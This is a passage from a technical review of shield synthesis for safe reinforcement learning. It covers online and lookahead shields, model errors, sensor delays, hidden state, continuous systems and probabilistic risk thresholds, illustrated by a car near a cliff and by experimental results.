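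*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) similarly reports that, for shields that limit quantities such as speed and acceleration, an iterative method beat direct synthesis when it could discard many states before each new round. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) instead solves parts of a model in parallel and shares information between the parts to link their states and actions.

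### Solving the game while the agent runs

A shield can postpone calculating which actions are safe until the agent needs the result. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for agents that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that drives down a corridor and chooses a direction at the end.

As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield starts to analyse the actions available at the other end. Other robots keep moving in the meantime, so the analysis covers every position they could have reached by the time the robot gets there. For each action, the shield builds a small MDP of the near future and computes the lowest possible probability of a violation within the next $k$ steps. It blocks an action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest action, so at least one action always remains.

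Each of four movers on a 10-by-10 grid can be in at most 4 cells after one step, 9 after two and 16 after three. A three-step analysis therefore covers at most $4^4 + 9^4 + 16^4$, or about 72,000, of the 100 million possible combinations of positions. The saving disappears as the horizon grows, since a mover in the middle of the grid can reach any cell within ten steps.

The method also suits maps that change or are unknown at design time, because it needs no precomputed table. But Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time, so the agent needs a safe way to wait if the analysis is late. They recommend the method only if the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis time. The car near the cliff has to decide at every step, which leaves almost no time for the analysis and makes the small MDPs grow quickly.

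An online shield has to keep computing after training. In most of the experiments by Könighofer and colleagues with a two-player version of the game *Snake*, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without one, even when the shield gave them negative rewards for blocked actions.

Waiting times can be short in practice. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also constructs a shield during operation, and its average query took less than 4 milliseconds even in the slowest setting, with episodes of 200 steps. Occasional queries could still be slow.

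### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of shielding with a short lookahead. The researchers had no model of the games, only the emulator that runs them. They wrote 43 safety rules, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*, and applied a shield to agents that were already trained.

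Before each action, the shield uses the emulator to try out sequences of $H$ actions. It then picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe sequence. The search doesn't need an opponent because the emulator is deterministic. With $n$ actions there are up to $n^H$ sequences, which is about 1.9 million for 18 actions and five steps. The shield usually tries far fewer, because it starts with what the agent would do anyway and searches for alternatives only if that breaks a rule.

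With a lookahead of five steps, the shielded agents always obeyed the rules whose violations could be prevented within the last ten frames. The shield could not enforce many of the other rules. With DQN, the older of the two kinds of agent tested, 26 of the 43 rules were broken in every run with or without the shield, and with IQN, the newer kind, 21 were. In *Bowling*, for example, a player who misses all the pins made the mistake hundreds of frames earlier. When the shield found no safe sequence, it let the agent carry out its original choice.

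The agents date from that time and provide little evidence about current ones, but the method has the same limitation with any agent. A lookahead of $i$ steps yields only $X_i$, the set that the winning-region algorithm reaches after $i$ rounds. This set may still contain dangerous states, such as $(5,3)$ in the car game after one round.

A finite lookahead can guarantee safety forever if it ends in a set that is already known to be winning. Let $T$ be a set of safe states in which the agent can stay, so that $T \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(T)$. The states from which the agent can safely reach $T$ within $i$ steps are given by

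$$
Y_0 = T, \qquad Y_{i+1} = T \cup \big(F_G \cap \mathrm{CPre}(Y_i)\big).
$$

From any state in $Y_i$, the agent can move safely into $T$ and then remain there. These sets grow towards the winning region from inside, while the sets of an ordinary lookahead shrink towards it from outside:

$$
Y_0 \subseteq Y_1 \subseteq Y_2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq W \subseteq \dots \subseteq X_2 \subseteq X_1 \subseteq X_0.
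$$

For the car, let $T$ contain the ten states with speed 0.

| Lookahead to a parked car | States known to be safe forever | Highest speed included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 10 | 0 |
| 1 step | 20 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 28 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 33 (all of $W$) | 3 |

A lookahead that is too short therefore makes this shield too strict, but not unsafe. Even a long lookahead may miss winning states, because an agent might be able to stay safe forever without entering $T$.

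Model predictive shielding, which Könighofer and colleagues describe as related work, is based on the same idea. Before each action, a program checks whether a fixed safe policy could still bring the system into a set of permanently safe states within $k$ steps. If not, the safe policy takes over. The check takes little computation because it follows a single policy, but it rejects actions after which only a different policy could recover. The program simulates what would happen, which, as Brorholt and colleagues point out, assumes a deterministic environment. The $N$-step check by Jin and colleagues avoids the problem of a finite horizon in another way, by accepting only states from which a given safety controller can keep the agent safe.

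### Using an order on states

If the car can stay safe from 6 units away at speed 3, it can also stay safe from 7 units away at the same speed. The agent can copy its choices from the nearer position, and if the same slips occur, the car will always be one unit farther from the edge. Once a solver has found that $(6,3)$ is winning, it can skip $(7,3)$ to $(10,3)$. Similarly, a slower car is at least as safe as a faster one at the same distance.

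Geeraerts and colleagues work out when such an order is valid. Call state $s$ at least as safe as state $t$ if the following conditions hold:

- For every move the agent has at $t$, it has a move at $s$ that leads to a state at least as safe.
- For every move the environment has at $s$, it has a move at $t$ that leads to a state no safer.
- If $s$ is unsafe, so is $t$.

The first condition applies in states where the agent moves, the second in states where the environment moves, and the third in both. Together they imply that if $t$ is winning, so is $s$, and if $s$ is dangerous, so is $t$.

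A solver therefore only has to store the states on the boundary. For the car, the winning states $(1,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(6,3)$ represent all 33, because every other winning state is at least as far away as one of them and no faster. Similarly, $(2,2)$ and $(5,3)$ represent the seven dangerous states. Three winning states would still be enough if the road were a thousand times as long.

The algorithm by Geeraerts and colleagues explores the game forward from the starting state and keeps two lists, one of states that are certainly losing and one of states that may be winning. When it reaches a state that is at least as safe as one on the second list, it postpones exploring that state. If the state on the list later turns out to be losing, the algorithm goes back and explores the postponed state. The algorithm can therefore finish without exploring every state.

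The order in which the solver explores states does not change the winning region, so it reduces neither safety nor permissiveness. Stopping early makes the shield less permissive, because it may leave many winning states unexplored. A solver for a shield with minimal interference therefore has to continue until it has found the whole boundary of the winning region.

States that are close together often allow the same actions, even if no such order exists. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that computes shields for systems with continuous motion, uses this to merge neighbouring cells into a decision tree after solving the game. This makes the stored shield smaller but does not reduce the number of cells to solve.

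An order that looks obvious can be wrong. Suppose a car can turn into an escape road only when it is exactly 4 units from the cliff. The state $(4,3)$ is now winning, but $(5,3)$ is still dangerous, because braking followed by a slip takes the car past the turning to $(2,2)$. A solver that used the order "farther is safer" would add $(5,3)$ to the winning region, and the shield would let the car into a state from which it could go over the edge. Checking the first condition reveals the mistake, because the agent has a move at distance 4 that it cannot match at distance 5.

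## When the model is incomplete or wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on three conditions. The model must allow every outcome that actually occurs. The game state stored in the shield must match the real situation, which requires correct and timely sensor reports. The environment must carry out the action that the shield sends. No solver can check these conditions, because they concern the world outside the game.

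If a shield enforces only a safety rule, its model can safely include outcomes that never occur, because they only make the shield stricter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that a shield that also keeps a goal within reach works in the real environment if the model lists exactly the outcomes with nonzero probability. With an extra outcome, such a shield can fail. For example, if the model includes a gust that could lift a drone out of a courtyard, but no such gust ever blows there, the shield may let the drone fly into the courtyard and get trapped.

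### When the environment leaves the model

Suppose the car near the cliff slips by two units instead of one. It is at distance 9 and speed 1, the agent chooses speed 2, and the car moves 4 units, to distance 5. The model allows only moves of 2 or 3 units. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the play therefore enters the paradise state and stays there, so the shield allows every action for the rest of the run.

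The car could still have stopped from distance 5 at speed 2, which lies in the winning region, and the original shield would have made it brake to speed 1. Without the shield, the agent may accelerate to speed 3. The car then reaches distance 2 or less and can no longer stop in time, even on a dry road.

An ordinary event can also switch the shield off if the engineer has left something out of the model. For example, if the water tank's model omits the outflow, the shield switches off the first time the valve is open and the level stays the same.

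It is easy to detect when the game enters the paradise state, so the shield can raise an alarm and switch to a fallback such as braking or landing. If the sensors determine the game state, as they do for the car, the shield can instead look up the observed state and continue from there, provided it is in the winning region. The guarantee then holds from that state until the system next departs from the model. For the tank, the shield would keep its count of how long the valve has been open and update only the water level to the observed value.

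If two-unit slips can happen again, the model should include them. Solving the game with these slips included raises the minimum safe distance from 3 to 4 at speed 2 and from 6 to 8 at speed 3.

### When an action does not have its modelled effect

Brakes can fail, leaving the car at its old speed. If the model lets the environment make the brakes fail at any step, the environment will do so at every step. A moving car then never stops, and the winning region shrinks to the ten states in which the car is already parked. Könighofer and colleagues likewise argue that, for sensors and actuators in general, a model without faults is too optimistic and one in which the parts always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

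Limiting the number of failures gives a more useful game. If we assume the brakes fail at most once during a run, the game state must record whether the failure has already happened, which doubles the number of states.

| Speed | Least safe distance, brakes always work | Least safe distance, one failure still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |

The engineer needs a reason to believe the limit holds, such as a backup brake that takes over after the first failure. A failure rate alone is not enough to support a shield's absolute guarantee.

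### When reports arrive late

If sensor reports arrive one step late, the shield has only the previous state and the action taken since. Suppose the last report put the car at distance 8 and speed 2, and the agent has since held that speed. The car is now at distance 6, or at 5 if it slipped. Holding speed 2 again is safe only at distance 6 or more, so the shield has to make the car brake. If the report had shown distance 9, the car would now be at 7 or 6 and could hold its speed. Allowing for a possible slip therefore requires one extra unit of distance, and each further step of delay while the car is moving requires another.

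Unlike the agent in the two-lane game, the car loses only some room, because hard braking is the best response wherever it is.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured how much delay reduces an agent's performance on a task by simulating a robot that collects treasures on a grid while a child chases it. The shield had to prevent collisions whatever the child did. The researchers averaged the results over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each.

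| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

The robot lost 37% of its treasures at a delay of three steps, and more than half of this loss already occurred at a delay of one step.

In these plays, the shield chose its replacement action by robustness, the smallest number of steps from a state to an unsafe one. Since the robot's current state was uncertain, the shield picked the action with the highest average robustness over the possible states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried averaging the longest delay at which each state would still be winning. This rule reduced interventions from 107.5 to 95.9 at a delay of one step, but made no difference at three. It takes longer to compute, because the program has to solve the game for every delay up to a chosen maximum.

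These shields guarantee safety for delays up to the number of steps assumed in the game. A report that arrives later is another case the model doesn't cover.

### When part of the state is hidden

If a distance sensor reads one unit too high, its readings still look normal, so the shield cannot detect the error. It will let the car hold speed 2 at a true distance of 5, from which two slips can carry the car over the edge. If the engineer knows that the sensor can be wrong by one unit, the shield can treat each reading as a set of possible distances.

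In general, the shield stores the set $B$ of all states that fit what it has observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

$$
B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ fits } z \text{ and can follow some } s \in B \text{ after } a \,\}.
$$

The shield allows an action only if every set of states that could result from it is winning. This check does not use probabilities, because whether a set is winning depends only on which states it contains.

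A set of possible states can be losing even if every state in it is winning. Suppose fog hides an obstacle in one lane of the two-lane road. Wherever the obstacle is, the car can avoid it by taking the other lane, but when the shield cannot rule out either position, neither lane is safe. The engineer therefore has to solve a new game whose states are sets, and $n$ states have $2^n - 1$ nonempty subsets. For the car's 40 safe states, that is about a trillion. Most of them never occur, but deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm will be impractically slow on some hidden-state problems. Könighofer and colleagues suggest settling for a shield that allows only some of the safe actions, which is easier to compute.

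*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tested shields of this kind on six grid worlds with obstacles, moving robots or limited fuel. A program based on satisfiability solving computed each shield within a few minutes. The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the six worlds. Each run had 5,000 training episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

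| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The researchers also gave unshielded agents the set of possible states as an extra input. This helped them learn but did not make them safe, since the set summarises the past and does not indicate which actions are dangerous.

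Phasing out the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly, though it did not eliminate violations. It could be reasonable where an accident is only a nuisance and the shield is too strict.

A shield can also lead the agent to gather information. In one environment, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a robot it could see only from nearby. It could also scan to find out more. When the shield blocked two of its directions, the agent scanned, which reduced the number of possible states. The shield made little difference to the reward there. An agent choosing at random reached the goal in about 1% of attempts without the shield and 8% with it.

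### Dividing a continuous world into cells

When an engineer divides continuous quantities such as distance and speed into cells, a cell counts as safe only if all its points are safe. The environment may move the play from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ after action $a$ if $a$ can lead from some point of $C$ to some point of $C'$. Under these two rules, a shield for the cells is also a shield for the continuous system.

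The car game already has this form if slips can have any length up to one unit and the shield rounds distances down. The cell from 5 to just under 6 then replaces distance 5. A real car at speed 3 can stop from any distance greater than 5, but the shield requires at least 6 because the cell below 6 includes 5 itself. Cells half as wide would lower the requirement to 5.5 but double the number of cells. *Uppaal Coshy* lets the user choose a different width for each quantity, so an engineer can use narrow cells only where precision matters.

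The hard part is finding out which cells can follow which. For motion described by trigonometric functions, for example, the question is undecidable in general. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) use sampling instead. Their program picks evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates one step from each and records the cells in which the simulations end. It also samples random influences, or uses their worst value if the engineer knows it.

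Sampling weakens the guarantee because it can miss some of the opponent's moves. Suppose a program samples only the middle of each cell and a slip of half a unit. From distance 5.5 at speed 3, braking takes the car to distance 3, from which it can stop, so the program marks the cell from 5 to 6 as winning. It does not test the full slip from distance 5, which takes the car to distance 2 at speed 2 and perhaps over the edge one step later.

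The paper's main example is a bouncing ball that must never come to rest. Every tenth of a second, a player decides whether to hit it, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield on a million runs of an agent that acted at random. They found an unsafe run with about 900,000 cells and two sample points per dimension, but none with four points.

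In one comparison, a shield that is safe by construction was computed with JuliaReach, a program that finds a set certain to contain every possible next state. JuliaReach needed a grid of about 3.6 million cells and took 41 hours. Sampling four points per dimension on the same grid took 19 minutes, and the two shields largely agreed.

For the sampled shields of the ball, Brorholt and colleagues report a probability of at least 99.9999% that a run is safe, with 99% confidence. That seems slightly too high, since a million runs without a failure support only about 99.9995%, the figure they give for their other examples. The reported probability also applies only to an agent that acts at random. They used a random agent because a trained one may seldom test the shield. But a trained agent could also seek out a flaw that random play rarely reaches, if there is reward nearby.

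Their voltage converter shows that testing can miss an incomplete model. On the coarsest grid, two sample points per dimension gave a shield that passed every test run, although the game behind it lacked some of the environment's moves. With three or four points, the program found more of these moves and classified even the starting state as dangerous. Finer grids gave shields at every sampling density tried.

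### Rules with arithmetic

A grid is unnecessary if the rule only compares numbers. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) build shields from temporal logic in which comparisons such as $y > 9$ replace simple yes-or-no statements. The comparisons come from a first-order theory, such as the arithmetic of whole or real numbers (*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, 2025).

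In the main example, the environment picks a whole number $x$ at each step and the agent answers with a whole number $y$. The rule is

$$
G\big((x < 10) \rightarrow X(y > 9)\big)\ \wedge\ G\big((x \geq 10) \rightarrow (y \leq x)\big).
$$

Although $x$ and $y$ can take infinitely many values, this rule depends only on whether $x$ is below 10, whether $y$ is above 9 and whether $y$ is at most $x$. A program works out which combinations of answers to these three questions the agent can still achieve after each $x$.

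| Environment's number | $y > 9$ and $y \leq x$ | $y > 9$ and $y > x$ | $y \leq 9$ and $y \leq x$ | $y \leq 9$ and $y > x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 9 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| 9 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| 10 or more | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

The environment therefore has only three moves, and an ordinary solver can handle the resulting finite game. During operation, the shield sorts each $x$ into its row, finds the combinations the game allows and converts one back into a number if it has to replace the agent's answer. If the environment plays 5 and then 10, the agent's second answer must be above 9 and at most 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10.

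A shield exists for the original rule exactly when one exists for the finite game produced by this translation. If the rule required an answer above 10 instead of above 9, the same two moves would leave the agent without an answer, so no shield could exist.

However, the method does not replace a model of motion. As Rodríguez and colleagues define the language, each comparison involves numbers from a single step. The language cannot express that the car's next distance equals its present distance minus its speed, so a shield for the car near the cliff still requires a grid or a solver for infinite games.

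### Learning the model from runs

If nobody has a model, a program can try to build one while the agent learns. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that collects the agent's runs in a tree and merges points that seem to represent the same state. The result is a finite automaton that reproduces every run so far. The program solves a safety game on this automaton, gives the agent the resulting shield and repeats the process as new runs come in.

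Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in that exact situation. If the program merges too many points, the shield also blocks harmless actions. This is a particular danger early on, when there are few runs to show that a merge is wrong. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the runs from both share a long enough continuation.

The game treats actions that the agent has not yet tried as safe, because blocking them all would stop the agent from exploring. The agent can still have an accident the first time it tries an action, or when the environment responds in a way that the program has not seen before. It can even repeat an accident in a state it has visited before if the program does not recognise that state.

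Suppose the car reaches distance 2 at speed 2, brakes, slips and goes over the edge. The next time it is in that state, the optimistic shield blocks braking, the only action that could have saved it on a dry road, but still allows it to hold its speed or accelerate. Unless the program can generalise from other states, the car has to go over the edge after each of the three actions before the shield treats the state as dangerous.

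Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, training each agent 30 times. The average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell in all seven, by about 77% in a car-racing game but only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, with two robots on a 5-by-5 grid. In the robot task, the finished policy was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Repeatedly rebuilding the automaton and the shield added up to two and a half hours to training.

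The shield provably prevents all violations eventually if the agent keeps trying every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The proof also assumes that the two players' moves fully determine what happens next, and it gives no bound on the number of accidents before the shield prevents them all.

Newer work instead treats whatever the data do not support as dangerous. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) start from a small set of states already known to be safe and try to enlarge it using recorded transitions. They assume that the unknown probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, so the program has to estimate only the weights. It allows for estimation error by using conservative bounds on the probability of staying safe.

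For a given region $\Omega$, let $Q(\Omega)$ be the set of states from which the agent can stay in $\Omega$ for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The program computes an estimate $\widetilde{Q}(\Omega)$ that satisfies

$$
\Pr\big(\widetilde{Q}(\Omega) \subseteq Q(\Omega)\big) \geq \eta.
$$

This guarantee is weaker than that of a safety game. It covers only $N$ steps, it allows a risk of $\varepsilon$ within them, and with probability up to $1-\eta$ the data cause the program to include a state wrongly.

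The bound also applies only to a region chosen before the program uses the data, and the proof requires a separate, independent dataset for each of the $N$ steps. A working shield needs a region that the agent can stay in, and the program finds one by testing successive candidates on the data. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same data for this search, and again for each update during operation, goes beyond what they have proved. They call the online version a "practical data-driven shielding template", and certifying the region it finds requires a further argument.

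## Allowing a small probability of harm

A safety game is no help when harm is possible after every action. Suppose that at any step a gust may push even a parked car one unit towards the cliff. The car cannot reverse, so an opponent who sends a gust at every step can push it over the edge from any distance, and the winning region is empty. But if the probability of a gust is 1% at each step, a car parked 10 units from the edge has less than a one in ten million chance of going over within 100 steps.

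### Blocking actions by their risk

A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities in the MDP and blocks an action only if it is too risky. Let $p_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that the agent can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For any other state, $p_0(s) = 0$ and

$$
p_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\; p_{h-1}(s').
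$$

The number $r_h(s,a)$ is the risk of action $a$ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if its risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, and their winning region contains every state with at least one safe action. A program can compute all the risks in time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and $h$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and no limit on $h$, the shield allows the same actions as the most permissive strategy of the safety game in which the agent moves first.

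Suppose there are no gusts, but a moving car slips with probability 0.1 at each step. If the car brakes as hard as it can, it goes over the edge with probability 0.01 from distance 5 at speed 3, 0.1 from distance 2 at speed 2, and 0.19 from distance 4 at speed 3. From the other four dangerous states, the car is certain to go over. This table gives the smallest distance at which the shield allows each new speed.

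| New speed | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

At distance 8, for instance, choosing speed 3 takes the car to distance 5, or to distance 4 if it slips. The risk is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.028$, which is acceptable only under the largest of the three thresholds.

The gusts show why $h$ is usually finite. Given unlimited time, they push a parked car over the edge with probability 1 from every distance. Every action would then have a risk of 1, and the shield would block them all. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs. A shorter horizon also saves computing time, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which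 describes the Pac-Man shield, adds that errors in a learned model accumulate over a longer horizon.

On the windy drone map, where the shield with a threshold of 0 forced the longest route, Könighofer and colleagues also tested thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shields look 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. With either of the two higher thresholds, the drone could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a threshold of 0. The experiment covers only one map, but it shows that allowing a small risk can recover most of the reward lost to an absolute guarantee.

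### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold can leave the agent without any action, for example when even the safest one has a risk of 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Jansen and colleagues avoid the need for a fallback by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action $a$ if

$$
\delta \cdot r_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r_h(s,a'),
$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk. The safest action always passes this test. The designer can also lower $\delta$ while the agent runs if it stops making progress, and raise it again later.

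The rule can be too lax or too strict. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, $\delta = 0.5$ allows an action with a risk of 0.8. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk, for any $\delta > 0$. The car at distance 8 can always brake safely, so this shield would block speed 3, which has a 2.8% risk.

Jansen and colleagues also tested their shield in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful training episodes from 16% to 71%. But they acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the safety requirement with high probability.

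### How small risks add up

The review illustrates this problem with a mission of four steps. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The probability of an accident over the whole mission must not exceed 0.1.

If the agent takes B now and A from then on, the total risk is 0.1. A shield that assumes the safest possible behaviour after each action therefore allows B at the first step. If no accident happens, it allows B again at the second step for the same reason, and at the third and fourth. An agent that always takes B has a total risk of

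$$
1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,
$$

more than three times the limit.

Könighofer and colleagues choose to allow B at every step, after considering two alternatives. The first is a shield that allows B only if the agent has not taken it before, which keeps the mission within the limit. They object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. The second is a shield that forbids B altogether, but in other environments this kind of rule may leave the agent with no allowed action.

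That choice makes sense if the designer wants to limit the risk of each decision, since the risks an agent has already survived do not make the next one larger. But this shield does not enforce a requirement such as "at most one mission in ten may end in an accident", which limits the risk as assessed before the mission starts.

Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter test, which is based on the worst choices the agent could make after each action. It does guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, but here it would block even A at the first step, because the agent might then take B at all three remaining steps, with a risk of $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$.

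### Why no shield can be both safe and permissive

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* examines whether a better rule could enforce a limit on the whole run without blocking more than necessary. It calls a policy safe if its total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a limit $\nu$. A good shield should then have two properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the behaviour that results from the shield's corrections is safe.
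- **Permissiveness:** if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes its choices.

The shield may use the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. These probabilities matter because a policy can be safe even if some of its runs contain B more than once. For example, an agent that takes B with probability 1/4 at every step of the four-step mission has a safe policy, with a total risk of about 0.096.

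For $\nu = 0$, the shield that allows only risk-free actions has both properties, provided the agent has a risk-free policy. The paper proves that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment where no shield has both properties.

Its example, for a limit of 0.5, can be described as a drone flight. After take-off, the wind carries the drone to the left or the right of a building with equal probability. On each side, the drone can take a safe route or one that always ends in a crash. The other two states are the crash and a safe landing.

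| Policy | Probability of a crash | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal route on the left only | 0.5 | yes |
| Fatal route on the right only | 0.5 | yes |
| Fatal route on both sides | 1 | no |

A safe shield has to change the last policy on at least one side. Suppose it does so on the left. When the drone is there, nothing in its history distinguishes this policy from the one that takes the fatal route only on the left. The shield must therefore change that policy too, even though it is safe. The same argument applies on the right.

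The conflict can also occur with smaller limits. With a limit of 0.1, it occurs if the wind carries the drone to each side with probability 0.1 and to open ground otherwise. Only a limit of 0 removes it, because then a single fatal route makes the policy unsafe, whatever the agent would do on the other side.

The proof relies on the shield having no information about what the agent would have done elsewhere. If an agent submitted its complete policy before each run, a program could compute the policy's total risk and reject the policy if the risk was too high. But a learning agent keeps changing its policy, so the program would have to repeat this calculation after every change.

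### Assuming the best or the worst

Since no shield can have both properties, the paper constructs one shield for each. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk from the agent's choices so far and allows a new choice $d_t$ as long as

$$
\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(s_0 \dots s_k)\,\big(r(s_k, d_k) - p(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \nu - p(s_0).
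$$

Here $p$ and $r$ are the lowest risks over an unlimited time horizon, $d_k$ is the agent's possibly random choice in state $s_k$, and $\Pr(s_0 \dots s_k)$ is the probability of the path up to $s_k$. Above this limit, only the safest actions remain.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It starts with the highest possible total risk and subtracts the risk that the agent's safe choices have removed. The agent may take risks only once the remaining total is within the limit.

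In the four-step mission, the optimistic shield allows B at any one step. The first B uses up the limit of 0.1, and a second would add $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The pessimistic shield starts with a worst-case risk of 0.34, so it makes the agent take A three times. The worst case is then a single B with a risk of 0.1, so the shield allows B at the fourth step.

For the drone beside the building, the optimistic shield allows the fatal route on both sides, so an agent whose policy chooses it always crashes. The pessimistic shield blocks it on both. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but can allow an unsafe one, while the pessimistic shield always enforces the limit but blocks some safe policies.

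### Safe shields that cannot allow more

*Saturated* shields lie between these extremes. A shield is saturated if it is safe and allowing anything more would make it unsafe. For the drone, one saturated shield allows the fatal route only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third kind divides the risk, allowing the fatal route with probability up to $q$ on the left and up to $1-q$ on the right. A safety game has a unique most permissive strategy, but here the designer has to choose among many shields, none of which is more permissive than all the others.

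The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists but gives no method for computing one directly. Its program starts with the shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's proposed choices. It adds each choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The shield is safe after every addition and approaches a saturated one. The final shield depends on the order of the log, since an unimportant early choice can use up allowed risk that a more useful later choice needs.

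The program can also build the shield while the agent runs. It blocks a risky choice the first time and, if the choice passes the test, allows it from the next episode on. Allowing it immediately would be unsafe, because the shield would allow the fatal route on whichever side the wind had taken the drone, and the total risk would be 1.

The experiments used four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table gives results for a drone model with 1,859 states, in which the agent pursued reward without regard to safety. Without a shield, its risk was 0.240. Each entry shows the agent's risk with the shield, followed by the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

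| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0.000, 21% | 0.000, 21% | 0.000, 21% |
| Threshold on each action's added risk | 0.001, 21% | 0.001, 21% | **0.240, 100%** |
| Built from a log | 0.010, 22% | 0.050, 26% | 0.200, 66% |
| Built during operation | 0.009, 21% | 0.049, 25% | 0.160, 54% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.000, 21% | 0.000, 21% | 0.054, 24% |

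At the highest limit, the threshold shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The shield built from a log used the whole limit and allowed three times as many choices as the strictest shield. A shield that ignored history had to treat all paths to a state alike and gained little here. In a model of a device's power management, however, it was sometimes the most permissive safe shield.

The threshold shield did better in the largest model. With a limit of 0.2, the same kind of agent had a risk of 0.139 when shielded, and the shield allowed 92% of its choices, compared with 74% for the shield built from a log. A threshold can therefore work well, but the designer has to compute the agent's total risk to know whether it does.

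Building a shield from a log did not help an agent that acted at random in the model with 1,859 states, at any of the three limits. Random runs probably repeat a history too rarely for the additions to matter. In most other cases, the shield was close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions. The pessimistic shield was too strict to be useful, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the threshold.

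### Giving the agent a risk budget

The agent itself can decide in advance how to distribute the permitted risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $b$ to each state, the highest probability of harm still permitted from there. At the start, $b$ is the limit for the whole run. With each action $a$, the agent also assigns a budget $b'(s')$ to every possible next state, subject to

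$$
\sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\, b'(s') \le b, \qquad b'(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.
$$

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than its budget allows. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from $s'$, so the agent never enters a state with a risk budget it cannot stay within. The agent may also randomise between actions, as long as the average satisfies the first condition.

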